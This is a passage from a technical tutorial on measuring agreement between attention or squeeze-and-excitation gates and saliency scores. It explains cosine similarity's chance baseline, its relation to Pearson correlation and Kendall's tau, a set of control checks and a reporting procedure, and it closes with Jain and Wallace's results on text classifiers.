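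Rank-biased overlap is now common in work on explanations. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses it instead of tau because disagreements at the top of a ranking matter more than those at the bottom. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses it to compare rankings of text passages before and after a model was trained further. Its comparison of four attribution methods gave similar results with p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, which is a useful check on an otherwise arbitrary choice of p.

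In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to SHAP, a popular method that estimates each feature's contribution by sampling. In one example, they ran SHAP twice on the same model and the same applicant's loan refusal, and the two explanations shared none of their top three features. Repeated explanations often looked stable when measured by the ordinary distance between their score vectors, even though their top features had changed.

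Hwang and colleagues also used a different baseline. Their random rankings were disturbed copies of one shared order, because repeated runs of the same method ought to agree. Unrelated lists are the right baseline for detecting any agreement between gates and saliency scores. But an explanation has to do much better than chance, and a baseline of disturbed copies could show how much disorder a given tau represents.

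## Cosine similarity

Unlike Kendall's tau, cosine similarity hardly depends on the order of unimportant features. But attention weights and saliency scores can easily have a cosine of 0.7 even when they are unrelated, because both are lists of positive numbers.

### Calculating the cosine

For two lists of scores x and y, the cosine is

cos = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖·‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

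In the example with four channels, the gates are 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, and the contributions are 4.00, 0.52, 2.16 and 1.12. The products of each gate and its contribution add up to 4.06, and the gate and contribution vectors have lengths of 1.06 and 4.71. The cosine is therefore 4.06 / (1.06 × 4.71) = 0.81, even though tau is −0.33.

The cosine is high because none of the scores is negative. This means it can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only if no channel has a positive score in both lists. Sigmoid gates are always positive, so a single channel with a positive contribution keeps the cosine above zero. The cosine stays between 0.80 and 0.85 for all 24 ways of assigning the four contributions to the four channels, including the one that exactly reverses the order of the gates.

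Psychologists use cosine similarity, under the name Tucker's congruence coefficient, to check whether two studies of a questionnaire have found the same underlying traits. They have known for decades that it overestimates agreement when most entries have the same sign in both lists. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1964 example of a list of positive numbers whose coefficient with any reordering of itself is at least 0.67.

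### How the cosine depends on the Pearson correlation

The Pearson correlation r is the cosine of the two lists after subtracting each list's mean. The ordinary cosine depends on r and on how much each list varies relative to its mean. Let x̄ and ȳ be the means and sₓ and s_y the standard deviations, calculated by dividing by n.

1. By the definition of r, the average of the products xᵢyᵢ is x̄ȳ + r·sₓ·s_y.
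2. The average of the squares is x̄² + sₓ² for the first list and ȳ² + s_y² for the second.
3. The cosine is the average product divided by the square root of the product of the two average squares, because the factors of n cancel.
4. If both means are positive, dividing the top and bottom by x̄ȳ replaces each standard deviation with a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean.

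The result is

cos = (1 + r·CVₓ·CV_y) / √((1 + CVₓ²)(1 + CV_y²))

In the example, the gates have a CV of 0.042, the contributions have a CV of 0.68, and r is −0.59, so the numerator is 1 − 0.017 = 0.983. A fairly strong negative correlation therefore lowers the cosine by less than 2 per cent, from 0.83 to 0.81.

Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived an equivalent formula for maps of scientific literature. They wanted to know which cosine corresponds to a Pearson correlation of zero, so that their maps could leave out links between unrelated researchers, but found that no single value works. For 24 researchers, with lists showing which of 279 papers cited each one, the corresponding cosine was between about 0.07 and 0.22. When the lists instead counted how often papers cited each pair of researchers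 together, it was between 0.23 and 0.40.

### The chance baseline

Setting r to zero gives the chance baseline:

baseline = 1 / √((1 + CVₓ²)(1 + CV_y²))

This is also the exact average of the cosine over every shuffle of one of the lists. The table gives baselines for some typical distributions. In a uniform distribution, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. An exponential distribution has many small values and a few large ones, and its CV is 1. The last column shows the formula's values for r = −1 and r = 1.

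| Attention weights | Saliency scores | Baseline | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Exponential | 0.71 | Always 0.71 |
| CV of 0.1 | Exponential | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Uniform | Exponential | 0.61 | 0.26 to 0.97 |
| Exponential | Exponential | 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

These figures are calculated for long lists, not measured from a network. Some of the limits are wider than the possible range. For instance, two exponential lists can't have a correlation of −1, so their cosine can't fall below about 0.18.

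The second row shows that the cosine depends only weakly on r when the gates have similar values. With a gate CV of 0.1 and a saliency CV of 1, the cosine must lie between 0.63 and 0.77 for any r, and raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises it only from 0.70 to 0.74. A researcher therefore has to measure the spread of the gates before interpreting a cosine.

If all the gates are equal, the cosine only measures how evenly the saliency scores are spread. Cancer researchers use it for this purpose on a tumour's mutational profile, which lists how common each type of mutation is. *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis* defines the flatness of a profile as its cosine with a list of equal numbers, so flatness is 1/√(1 + CV²).

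Inactive channels lower the baseline because they have a saliency score of zero but still have a gate. With equal gates, the baseline is proportional to the square root of the share of active channels. If half the channels are inactive and the others have exponentially distributed saliency scores, the baseline falls from 0.71 to 0.50. Two layers can therefore have very different cosines just because one has more inactive channels.

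A reader who knows both CVs can in principle solve the formula for the Pearson correlation r, but calculating r from the original scores is much safer. Published cosines usually have only one or two decimal places, and in the four-channel example a change of 0.01 in the cosine corresponds to a change of about 0.42 in r.

### More features do not lower the baseline

Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles if their positive and negative entries balance out. Their cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, where n is the number of features, which is 0.125 for 64 features and 0.022 for 2,048. If the entries don't balance out, a cosine of 0.7 can be due to chance even over hundreds of channels.

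For non-negative scores, adding features from the same distributions doesn't change the average baseline cosine and only reduces the variation around it. Shuffling one of two lists of uniformly distributed scores gives an average cosine of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for 64 features and 0.006 for 2,048.

Egghe and Leydesdorff write that the cosine at r = 0 decreases with n, but they hold the ratio of each list's sum to its Euclidean norm constant. If each list's CV is held constant instead, that ratio grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the decrease.

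Bergstrom, Barnes and colleagues (2020) took this baseline into account in *Generating realistic null hypothesis of cancer mutational landscapes using SigProfilerSimulator*. They noted that random non-negative profiles have an average cosine similarity of 0.75, and treated two mutational profiles as the same if their similarity was at least 0.85. This threshold is only 0.10 above the baseline, but because the profiles covered 1,536 types of mutation, random profiles had less than a one in a million chance of reaching it.

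Other papers don't account for the baseline. *The mutREAD method detects mutational signatures from low quantities of cancer DNA* says independent profiles have a cosine of 0, which is only possible if no mutation type occurs in both. *Mutational signatures*, a guide to experimental design, warns that a cosine of 0.8 doesn't imply a high correlation and that the cosine works best for profiles with prominent peaks. The formula explains why, since a profile with tall peaks has a large CV and therefore a low baseline.

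There are two common ways to simulate the baseline. *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* compares each cosine with those of random lists drawn from a uniform distribution. *Distinct mutational signatures characterize concurrent loss of polymerase proofreading and mismatch repair* shuffles the entries of its own profiles 10,000 times. Shuffling is better for gates and saliency scores because it preserves the actual spread of each list. Uniform lists would set the baseline at 0.75 even for data where it should be 0.50, which could hide real agreement.

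### The effect of absolute values

Signed saliency scores can have a mean near zero, in which case the baseline is also near zero. Taking absolute values raises the baseline because it makes every score non-negative. For two unrelated lists from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the average cosine is zero with signs and 2/π, or 0.64, without them. If the gates are all equal and only the saliency scores come from this distribution, removing the signs raises the baseline from zero to 0.80.

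FullGrad takes absolute values before it combines its maps. Srinivas and Fleuret mention that the positive and negative parts of a map can instead be shown separately, which preserves the signs. Each part is still non-negative, so it has its own baseline. For equal gates and normally distributed scores, the baseline for the positive part is 0.56.

Keeping the signs doesn't make the cosine easier to interpret. If the saliency scores have a mean of zero, the cosine equals r·CVₓ / √(1 + CVₓ²), where CVₓ is the CV of the gates. With a gate CV of 0.1, even a perfect correlation produces a cosine of only 0.10. Ye and colleagues reported a cosine above 0.7, which suggests that their saliency scores were mostly positive, unless their gates varied a great deal.

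Taking absolute values can also reveal a real similarity that has little to do with what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and used the Spearman rank correlation to compare the new saliency maps with the originals. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a clear correlation remained between the maps' absolute values.

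The Spearman correlation has a chance baseline of zero with or without signs, so this similarity wasn't an artefact of the measure. Both methods multiply a gradient-based quantity by the image, so pixels with large values tend to get large scores whatever the weights are. The cosine similarity between the absolute maps would reflect both this shared pattern and cosine's positive chance baseline for absolute values.

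### Adding a constant to every score

Adding a constant to every score in a list changes the cosine similarity but not the Pearson correlation or Kendall's tau. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how badly this can affect the scoring of a neuron's text description, such as "dogs". Each measure in the study compares the neuron's activations over many inputs with labels marking which inputs contain the described concept.

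The two main tests start from the correct labels. One test removes a random half of the positive labels, and the other doubles their number by adding false ones. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Cosine similarity fell for 99.45 per cent of neurons with missing labels and 99.26 per cent with extra labels, and was one of only five measures out of 18 to pass. Spearman correlation fell for only 64.05 and 49.21 per cent, because it depended mostly on the many inputs that neither activated the neuron nor contained the concept.

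Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure identified the correct description for neurons with known functions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, Pearson correlation averaged 0.8765, cosine similarity 0.8666 and Spearman correlation 0.0853.

Cosine similarity was also tested on a network that was trained on photographs of birds and whose neurons stand for named concepts. Adding 1 to every activation cut the cosine's score on the same task from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while Pearson's stayed at 0.8883. The paper's text gives the cosine's drop as 99.07 to 0.93 per cent, which doesn't match its table, but the score collapses in both.

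For example, a neuron could have an activation of 1 for ten of 100 images and 0 for the rest. The correct concept is present in exactly those ten images, and a much more general concept is present in 90 images, including those ten.

| Concept | Cosine | Cosine after adding 1 | Pearson, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (10 images) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| General (90 images) | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

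The added constant makes all the neuron's activations positive and fairly similar, so by cosine similarity the neuron looks most like a concept that is nearly always present. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this a flaw because a neuron's average activation has no functional importance. The next layer could cancel the constant by adjusting its biases. They recommend the Pearson correlation instead.

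### When zero has a meaning

That argument doesn't fully apply to gates. Adding 0.3 to every gate would add 30 per cent of each channel's original values to the layer's output, and the next layer's biases couldn't cancel this because the values change with the image. Zero also has a clear meaning for both gates and contributions, since a gate of zero silences the channel and a contribution of zero means that the channel added nothing to the output.

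Lovik and colleagues list sensitivity to added constants as an advantage of the congruence coefficient. They compare factor loadings, which measure how strongly each question relates to a trait. A loading of zero means no relationship, so two lists of loadings with the same pattern of highs and lows can describe different traits if one list is close to zero and the other is far above it.

Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean before computing the cosine, so it ignores whether the scores within a list are nearly equal. Suppose a classifier gives four words attention weights of 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25, and their saliency scores are 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The cosine is 0.998 because the words have nearly equal scores in both lists, but the Pearson correlation is −1 because it depends entirely on the tiny differences. The high cosine is still weak evidence that attention follows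 importance, since any two nearly flat lists would have a similarly high cosine.

Features that score zero in both lists leave the cosine unchanged but can greatly change the Pearson correlation. If the four-channel example had four more channels with gates and contributions of zero, r would change from −0.59 to 0.70, while the cosine would stay at 0.81. Sigmoid gates never reach zero, so this matters more for softmax attention, where many words can have weights and saliency scores close to zero.

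Software often rescales saliency scores to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the smallest score and dividing by the new maximum. Dividing has no effect on the cosine, which ignores overall scale and so can compare gates and saliency scores despite their different units. Subtracting the smallest score changes the meaning of zero from "no contribution" to "the least important channel". In the four-channel example, this lowers the cosine from 0.81 to 0.72 without changing r or tau.

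### Where the cosine works well

The cosine is most informative when a few features have most of the importance. In the earlier ten-word review, the attention weights that matched the saliency scores for "awful" and "boring" but reversed the order of the other eight words had a tau of −0.24, but their cosine is 0.9998. If attention uses the same ten values but ranks "awful" last, tau is 0.60 and the cosine is 0.42. The baseline for these values is only 0.22, which leaves a wide range of cosines to separate the two cases.

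Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used cosine similarity to compare each method's saliency map with the correct one. They knew which pixels should matter because they had placed small geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that gave no clue to the correct class. If a shape covers 2 per cent of an image and the correct map is zero everywhere else, a map that gives every pixel the same score has a cosine of only √0.02 ≈ 0.14. Domeniconi and colleagues also point out that a test based only on the order of pixels can't distinguish a map that highlights a small area from one that gives high scores to much of the image.

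Gates that are close together are a harder case, and comparing them with their own averages may help. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) did something similar with vectors from inside a small language model and an image model. They grouped the vectors into clusters and calculated the average cosine between the cluster centres, which was 0.362 for the language model and 0.298 for the image model. After they subtracted the dataset's average vector, the figures fell to 0.002 and −0.001, so the original similarity came almost entirely from an offset that all the vectors shared.

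Brzozowski and Chung subtracted from each entry its own average over the data, whereas a Pearson correlation subtracts the same number from every entry in a list. For gates, the researcher would subtract each channel's average gate over all images, and do the same for the saliency scores. A channel with an average gate of 0.90 and a gate of 0.88 for the current image would then have a score of −0.02, even if 0.88 was the largest gate in the layer. The cosine similarity between the two sets of differences would show whether channels with unusually high gates for an image also had unusually high saliency for it. But if the gates barely change between images, as in the networks that Huang and colleagues studied, the differences would be tiny and their direction might be mostly noise.

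## How to read a high cosine with a low rank correlation

A high cosine similarity can accompany a low Kendall's tau for two reasons, which have opposite meanings. If the scores in one list are nearly equal, the cosine is high almost regardless of the other list, so it isn't evidence of agreement. If the same few features dominate both lists, the cosine is high because of that agreement, and tau is low because the lists rank the low-scoring features differently. A researcher can't tell which happened from the two numbers alone.

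### Shared dominant features

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate real agreement with invented scores from two explanation methods for a seven-word film review:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

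Both methods give "great" a high score and the other six words scores near zero, but they rank those six words in opposite orders. All 15 pairs among the six words are therefore discordant. The six pairs that include "great" are concordant, so tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43.

The cosine is 0.995. The products of the paired scores sum to 0.8056, and "great" alone accounts for 0.80 of that. The Pearson correlation is 0.99, so the lists still agree after subtracting each list's mean. The chance baseline for the cosine of these two lists is only 0.22.

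Jukić and colleagues recommend the Pearson correlation over tau for this reason. They add that rankings are unstable when the most important words have similar scores. This matters less here, because swapping two words with adjacent ranks reverses only one of the 21 pairs and changes tau by about 0.10, while the reversed order of the six trivial words lowers tau far more.

However, a high cosine that depends on one dominant word is weak evidence that the methods agree. If we shuffled method B's scores among the seven words, "great" would receive the 0.80 one time in seven, and the cosine would then be at least 0.995. Otherwise it would be between 0.03 and 0.14. A cosine of 0.995 on one review could therefore be a coincidence, but ten such reviews in a row would happen by chance only about once in 280 million.

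### Nearly flat gates

Sigmoid gates often produce the other situation. *Competitive Inner-Imaging Squeeze and Excitation for Residual Network* (2018) plots the variance of the gates in each block of several networks. In some blocks of a 164-layer ResNet, ordinary squeeze-and-excitation gates had very low variance, which the paper describes as a very flat output.

A simple model illustrates how tau and the cosine behave in such a block. Let a channel's saliency score be c = s·w, where s is its gate and w is everything else that affects its contribution. Suppose that s and w are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. Let the standard deviation of the logarithm be 0.06 for s, so that a typical gate is within about 6 per cent of the median, and 0.8 for w, so that about two thirds of the channels have a w between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median.

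The log-normal shape is a reasonable assumption for w, because multiplying many independent positive factors tends to produce it. There is also some direct evidence. Chmiel, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) compared the sizes of nonzero gradients inside networks with fitted distributions in *Neural gradients are near-lognormal*. In six combinations of model and dataset, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions averaged 0.02 to 0.07 for the log-normal and 0.22 to 0.46 for the normal.

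The value of 0.8 has less support. Chmiel and colleagues found log-spreads between 2.5 and 5.5, but for individual gradient entries. A channel's score is a sum over many positions, which should make the spread considerably smaller. Nobody seems to have measured the spread of these channel scores, and 0.8 is simply a value that gives a cosine just above 0.7.

Tau follows from the model in three steps:

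1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln c = ln s + ln w. The variances add up to 0.06² + 0.8² = 0.6436, so the log-spread of the saliency scores is 0.802.
2. The correlation between ln s and ln c is 0.06/0.802 = 0.075, because the gates supply only a tiny part of the variation in ln c.
3. For normally distributed quantities with correlation r, τ = (2/π)·arcsin(r). Here that gives 0.048. Logarithms preserve order, so the original gates and saliency scores have the same tau.

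*Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (Rossell and Zwiernik, 2020) uses the same two facts about tau to estimate correlations from data whose original scale is unknown.

The arcsine can be derived geometrically from two randomly chosen channels. Let D be the difference between their log gates and D′ the difference between their log saliency scores, each scaled to have a variance of 1. The pair is discordant if D and D′ have opposite signs. Their correlation is r, so D′ = r·D + √(1 − r²)·E, where E is independent of D. The point (D, E) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs of D and D′ differ in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), so the probability of a discordant pair is arccos(r)/π. Tau is therefore 1 − 2·arccos(r)/π = (2/π)·arcsin(r). With r = 0.075, each wedge covers 85.7 degrees and 47.6 per cent of pairs are discordant.

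Hansen and Luo (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, trace the formula to Greiner in 1909 and an equivalent statement to Sheppard in 1899. It holds exactly for a wider family of distributions than the normal. They also found it a good approximation for two distributions outside that family, though one can construct cases where it fails badly.

The cosine is the average of s·c divided by the square root of the average of s² times the average of c². Since c = s·w, the average of s² cancels and leaves

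cos = (average of w) / √(average of w²) = exp(−0.8²/2) = 0.726

The gates have disappeared from the formula. In this model the cosine depends only on how unequal the other factors are.

If the same saliency scores are assigned to channels at random, so that they have nothing to do with the gates, tau is zero on average and the cosine is exp(−(0.06² + 0.802²)/2) = 0.724. This is a drop of 0.002, which doesn't show when the cosine is reported as "above 0.7".

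The next table adds other cases with the same gate spread. In the fourth row, channels whose other factors are large also tend to have larger gates, with a correlation of 0.5 between ln s and ln w.

| Relationship between gates and saliency | Tau | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposite orders | −1.00 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Gate multiplies an unrelated w | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Gate multiplies w and tends to follow it | 0.37 | 0.73 |
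| Exactly the same order | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The cosine rises by only 0.07 between complete disagreement and complete agreement about the order. Tau does change with the order, and it distinguishes the row in which the network favours important channels from the rows in which it doesn't.

### What the 2021 numbers can decide

Ye and colleagues reported a tau of about 0.05 and a cosine above 0.7 for most of their images. If their channel scores were sound, the low tau shows that gates don't rank a whole layer by importance. With nearly flat gates, the low tau is also evidence that the network doesn't give larger gates to channels that matter for other reasons, since even a moderate tendency to do so would produce a tau near 0.37.

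These numbers aren't enough to tell whether a gate affects importance. In the model, tau is 0.05 even though every gate multiplies its channel's contribution as designed. The network doesn't have to focus on anything to produce this value, because the gate is already a factor in the score. A tau of 0.05 isn't reliable evidence of that mechanical link either. The average tau for unrelated scores should be zero, but chance could also produce an average of 0.05 when both sets of scores keep a similar order from image to image.

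The interpretation depends heavily on the spread of the gates, which Ye and colleagues don't report. In the table, the log-spread of w stays at 0.8 and only the log-spread of the gates changes. The last column uses the same saliency scores in random order.

| Log-spread of gates | Tau if gate multiplies w | Cosine if gate multiplies w | Cosine if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
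| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

If the gates had a log-spread of 0.5, the mechanical link alone should give a tau of 0.36. A tau of 0.05 would then mean that large gates went mainly to channels whose other factors were small, with a correlation of about −0.56 between ln s and ln w. That would be much stronger evidence against the focusing explanation than the same tau with flat gates.

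A high cosine with a low tau can also occur when attention and saliency agree about the most important channels. For example, a layer of 64 channels might have two gates near 1 and 62 exponentially distributed gates that average 0.14, with saliency scores that follow the same distribution apart from their scale. If the same two channels top both lists in the same order, and the lists are otherwise unrelated, tau averages 0.06 and the cosine is about 0.73, nearly the same as in the log-normal model.

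In a squeeze-and-excitation network, flat gates are probably a better explanation for a high cosine with a low rank correlation than shared dominant features. Shared dominant features would require a few gates to be much larger than the rest, and none of the measurements of trained gates discussed earlier shows that pattern. Softmax attention can easily produce it, so this explanation is more plausible for text classifiers. Nobody has measured the gates of the network in the 2021 experiment, so either explanation could apply there.

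### Checks on the scores themselves

The two invented layers have almost the same tau and cosine, but a few more calculations distinguish them. The figures are approximate averages for layers with 64 channels.

| Measure | Nearly flat gates | Two shared dominant channels |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Coefficient of variation, gates | 0.06 | 1.22 |
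| Coefficient of variation, saliency | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Overlap of the top two channels | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Cosine after shuffling one list | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Cosine without the two largest saliency scores | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The coefficient of variation is the easiest check and should come first. If it is close to zero for either list, the cosine identity confines the cosine to a narrow range, and the value needs no further interpretation. If both coefficients are large, a high cosine requires an explanation.

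The Pearson correlation subtracts the means, which removes the part of the cosine that comes from all the scores being positive. It is close to tau when the gates are flat, but stays well above tau when the two score vectors share dominant features. In the seven-word review, the Pearson correlation is 0.99 and tau is −0.43.

Pearson correlation and cosine similarity sometimes differ less than this. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two attribution methods using Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Pearson and cosine typically ranked the input channels similarly by how well the two methods agreed. This may be because signed attributions can average close to zero, in which case subtracting the mean, as Pearson does, changes little. Gates are always positive, so Pearson correlation adds much more information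 for them.

A high Pearson correlation also needs checking. Hansen and Luo point out that the measure is sensitive to outliers, and a shared dominant feature is an outlier in both lists. This sensitivity helps if the feature really does matter most, but it is a weakness if the high scores come from something trivial, such as a channel that has large values for every image.

The overlap of the top k features shows directly whether the two lists agree about the features people care about. For the top two of 64 channels, the overlap expected by chance is 0.03. The researcher should choose k before seeing the results, or report several values, because there is usually some k that makes the agreement look good or bad.

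When attention weights and a saliency map share dominant features, their apparent agreement depends on a handful of scores. Removing "great" from the review lowers the cosine from 0.995 to 0.62 and the Pearson correlation from 0.99 to −1. The new cosine is below the chance baseline of 0.81 for the other six words.

With flat gates, removing the largest saliency scores makes the remaining scores more even, which raises the cosine. In the earlier example with four channels, removing the channel that contributes most raises the cosine from 0.81 to 0.89. Unless the researcher recomputes the baseline after each removal, this increase could look like better agreement among the minor channels.

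### Shuffled scores

Shuffling one list many times gives a chance baseline for the cosine. The share of shuffles with a cosine at least as high as the observed one shows how often a random ordering would produce it. Shuffling barely changes the cosine when the gates are flat, but in the review it lowers the average cosine from 0.995 to 0.22.

The difference between the observed cosine and its shuffled average is more informative than the cosine itself. In the 64-channel examples, both cosines are 0.73, but this difference is about 0.002 for flat gates and 0.32 for shared dominant channels. A tiny difference doesn't prove that flat gates are unrelated to saliency, because even an identical channel order would raise the cosine by only about 0.04. Tau is the better measure of a relationship when gates are flat.

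### Mismatched inputs

Shuffling can't show whether the agreement depends on the particular input. Some channels may have large gates and high saliency scores for every image, for instance because they detect edges, which most images contain. To check for this, the researcher can pair the gates from one image with the saliency scores from another. Each channel's gate is still compared with the same channel's saliency score, so any agreement that remains comes from stable properties of the channels.

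Suppose tau averages 0.05 for matching images, 0.04 for mismatched images and zero after shuffling. Most of the agreement would then reflect which channels are important in general, and only 0.01 would be specific to the image. The gates might still be useful for pruning, but they would be little help in explaining an individual prediction.

This control matters especially for squeeze-and-excitation networks. In networks like those in *ASR*, each channel's gate barely varies between images, so swapping the gates of two images changes almost nothing. If the saliency scores vary between images, the average tau should be about the same for matched and mismatched pairs, and the gates could not explain what distinguishes one image from another under any saliency method.

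With flat gates, the cosine stays high for mismatched images, just as it does after shuffling. With shared dominant features, the cosine should fall if different channels matter for different images and stay high if the same few channels always dominate. It helps to use mismatched pairs both from the same class and from different classes. A score that stays high only within a class suggests that the gates reflect what is typical of that class, such as cats, rather than what is in a particular image.

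For text, the features change between inputs. The fifth word of one review has no particular connection to the fifth word of another, so a mismatched pair mainly tests for effects of position. This is still useful because if both methods favoured the last word of every sentence, they would agree on "great" in the example for a reason unrelated to its meaning. In the language-model study by Maiorca and colleagues, which first removed average position effects, agreement almost vanished when the two sets of scores came from different documents.

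### Untrained networks

A further control is to recompute both the gates and the saliency scores in a network with random weights, then repeat the whole comparison between them. This shows how much agreement the architecture and the arithmetic produce before the network has learned anything. The idea comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who used random weights to test whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned.

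A newly initialised squeeze-and-excitation module usually has small sigmoid inputs, so most of its gates start near 0.5 and their cosine with the saliency scores should be high even before training. If an untrained network gives a cosine of 0.7 and a trained one gives 0.73, the higher value isn't evidence that training made the gates follow importance. A large gap is harder to interpret because training also changes the spread of both the gate values and the saliency scores, so each network needs its own shuffled baseline.

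Requiring all agreement to disappear would be too strict. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, note that a convolutional network with random weights can reach 4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet if only a linear layer on top of it is trained, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among 1,000 classes. The network's structure evidently preserves useful information about the image, so its saliency scores needn't be meaningless. Mucsányi and colleagues think it more sensible to require only that explanations change noticeably as the weights become more random.

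The result depends on how the weights are randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that some saliency methods responded to randomised weights, but warned that this depends on the randomisation technique. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaced the weights of convolutional and linear layers, starting at the output, but kept the trained values of the normalisation layers. In a comparison with gates, keeping those values would preserve learned differences in scale between channels, so the network would be only partly untrained. A report should list which parameters were random, including those inside the attention module.

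*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared saliency maps before and after randomising a network's layers. When the final classification layer was randomised, the rank correlation between the maps fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation. A control that uses only one of these measures could therefore make the remaining similarity look larger or smaller, depending on the measure. Researchers should use the same measures for the trained and untrained networks.

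Another control is to train a network on randomly assigned labels, as Adebayo and colleagues also did. Such a network can memorise its training images, and training can move its gates away from their starting values, so their spread may be more realistic than in an untrained network. But the network hasn't learned what distinguishes cats from dogs, so if its gates and saliency agree as closely as those of the normally trained network, that agreement can't depend on this knowledge.

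None of these controls establishes faithfulness. *Playing the network backward* argues that a saliency method can be sensitive to a network's parameters without correctly describing the network's computation. Likewise, even if gates and saliency scores agree only in trained networks, they could share an error.

### Averages and full distributions

An average over images can combine different cases. A mean cosine of 0.75 might come from 0.75 for every image, or from 0.99 for half of the images and 0.51 for the other half. The second result would suggest that the lists share dominant features for some images and not for others, which is a more interesting finding than moderate agreement everywhere. The chance baseline can also vary between images, because some activate many more channels than others.

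Jain and Wallace plotted histograms of tau for individual texts, which show how much the agreement varies. Separate histograms of tau and the cosine would not show how the two measures relate. If 60 per cent of images have a tau near 0.05 and 60 per cent have a cosine above 0.7, as few as 20 per cent might have both. Ye and colleagues report the typical values for most of their images, but do not make clear how many had both a low tau and a high cosine.

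A scatter plot of tau against cosine, with one point per image, can show whether the images fall into distinct groups. Subtracting the shuffled baseline from each cosine would make the groups easier to interpret. Images with nearly flat gates would then lie close to zero on the cosine axis, and images with shared dominant features would lie well above it, even if all of them had the same tau. The researcher could look at examples from each group instead of trying to explain an average that may describe neither.

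### A reporting procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first, and some of them can make later ones unnecessary.

1. State what the scores are. For channels, this means the layer, the number of channels, the step that turns a map into one score per channel, the treatment of signs and ties, and whether gradients flow through the gates.
2. Report the coefficient of variation of each list. If one is close to zero, say so and don't use the cosine as evidence of agreement.
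3. Compute tau, the Pearson correlation, the cosine and the overlap of the top k features for every input, with k fixed in advance.
4. Shuffle one list many times and report each measure next to its shuffled average. Apply the same shuffle to all images when testing an average over images.
5. If the cosine is clearly above its baseline, remove the largest features and recompute both.
6. Pair the attention weights of each input with the saliency scores of another, and report how much agreement remains.
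7. Repeat the comparison on several untrained networks with different random weights, and describe how they were initialised.
8. Plot the results for individual inputs, with tau and the cosine for the same input shown together.

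## Evidence from language models, and whether agreement is a fair test

Most comparisons of attention with saliency scores have used text classifiers and language models, not gated image networks, and have often found weak agreement. But these studies also give reason to doubt that agreement is a fair test, because saliency methods can disagree with one another as much as they disagree with attention.

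### The first correlations

Jain and Wallace introduced the test in 2019. Their networks had an encoder, which turns words into vectors, followed by one softmax attention layer, which mixes those vectors. They mainly compared a BiLSTM with an averaging encoder. The BiLSTM is a recurrent encoder that reads the text forwards and backwards, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole text. The averaging encoder transforms each word on its own.

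They held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, to measure how the prediction would change if a word changed slightly but kept the attention shown in the heat map. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between attention weights and gradients, with a separate figure for each class in two-class tasks.

| Task | Average length (tokens) | BiLSTM | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
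| Sentences from film reviews | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Business or world news | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

With the BiLSTM, attention and gradients put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order on IMDB, but only 54 to 57 per cent on 20 Newsgroups. Jain and Wallace suspect that the encoder lowers agreement because it mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them.

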